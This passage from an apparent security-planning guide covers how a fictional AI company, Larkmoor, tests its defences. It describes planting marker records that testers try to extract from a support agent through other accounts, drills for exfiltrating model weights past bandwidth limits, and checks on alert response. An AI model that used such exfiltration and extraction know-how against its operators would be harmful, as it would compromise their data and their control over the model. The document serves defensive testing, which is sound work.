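of the gap. The engineers should also train a second copy on answers from a free model. If that one reaches 50%, Larkmoor's answers contributed little that a rival couldn't get for nothing. The report should state how many queries went through before the first alert, and Larkmoor should delete the copies afterwards.

Larkmoor plants ten marker records in the file, each for an invented customer with a unique reference number, and testers try to get those numbers through tickets from other accounts. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 failed attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so the testers should vary their methods, and the test team should include people who didn't build the agent. Similar markers in the training storage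 would help Larkmoor recognise its data if someone offered it for sale.

In an **egress drill**, staff try to send a 400 GB file of random numbers, used in place of the real weights, out of the protected network by every route. A limit of 1 megabit per second lets through 10.8 GB a day, so if staff took two days to respond, 21.6 GB would get out. That is 5% of the weights as stored, but 38% of a copy compressed to 57.5 GB.

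To check that alerts reach someone who can act, the reviewer triggers a harmless alert at three o'clock on a Sunday morning and measures the time until somebody blocks the connection or account. Acknowledging the alert doesn't count, because the person on duty may have no authority to cut off a large customer. Any link that still runs at 10 gigabits a second needs an automatic cut-off, because an attacker could copy out the weights before anyone responded.

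After each test, the owner should record the date, the result and what the testers left out. The record would then show that the November egress test covered only one link and did not prove that the limit works.

### Common errors

A reviewer can spot several mistakes from the document alone.

| Error | How it shows in the document |
|---|---|
| Treating every goal as a break-in | Every route starts with an intruder on the network, and paying customers appear nowhere |
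| Recording only weight theft | The assets are all files, and the infrastructure team owns every row |
| Giving access no row of its own | Stolen keys appear only as a step towards something else, and nobody counts customers' bills |
| Counting a mitigation that nobody has tested | The evidence column repeats the description of the control or cites a policy, with no test date |
| Leaving query costs at last year's prices | The attacker's cost has no price per million tokens and no date beside it |

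An untested mitigation does the most damage when a team uses it to lower a row's estimated likelihood. If Larkmoor had assumed that the agent's new permissions cut the chance of a leak from 50% to 1%, its expected loss from customer files would have fallen from $2 million to $40,000, and it might have stopped considering that row before anyone tried the attack.

Out-of-date prices can also make the ranking wrong. If the price of output fell from $15 to $5 per million tokens, a million long answers would cost $50,000 instead of $150,000. The rival's gain would then be 100 times its cost instead of 33 times, a higher ratio than the key thief's. Larkmoor sets this price, so its sales team should tell the owner of row 1 before announcing a discount.
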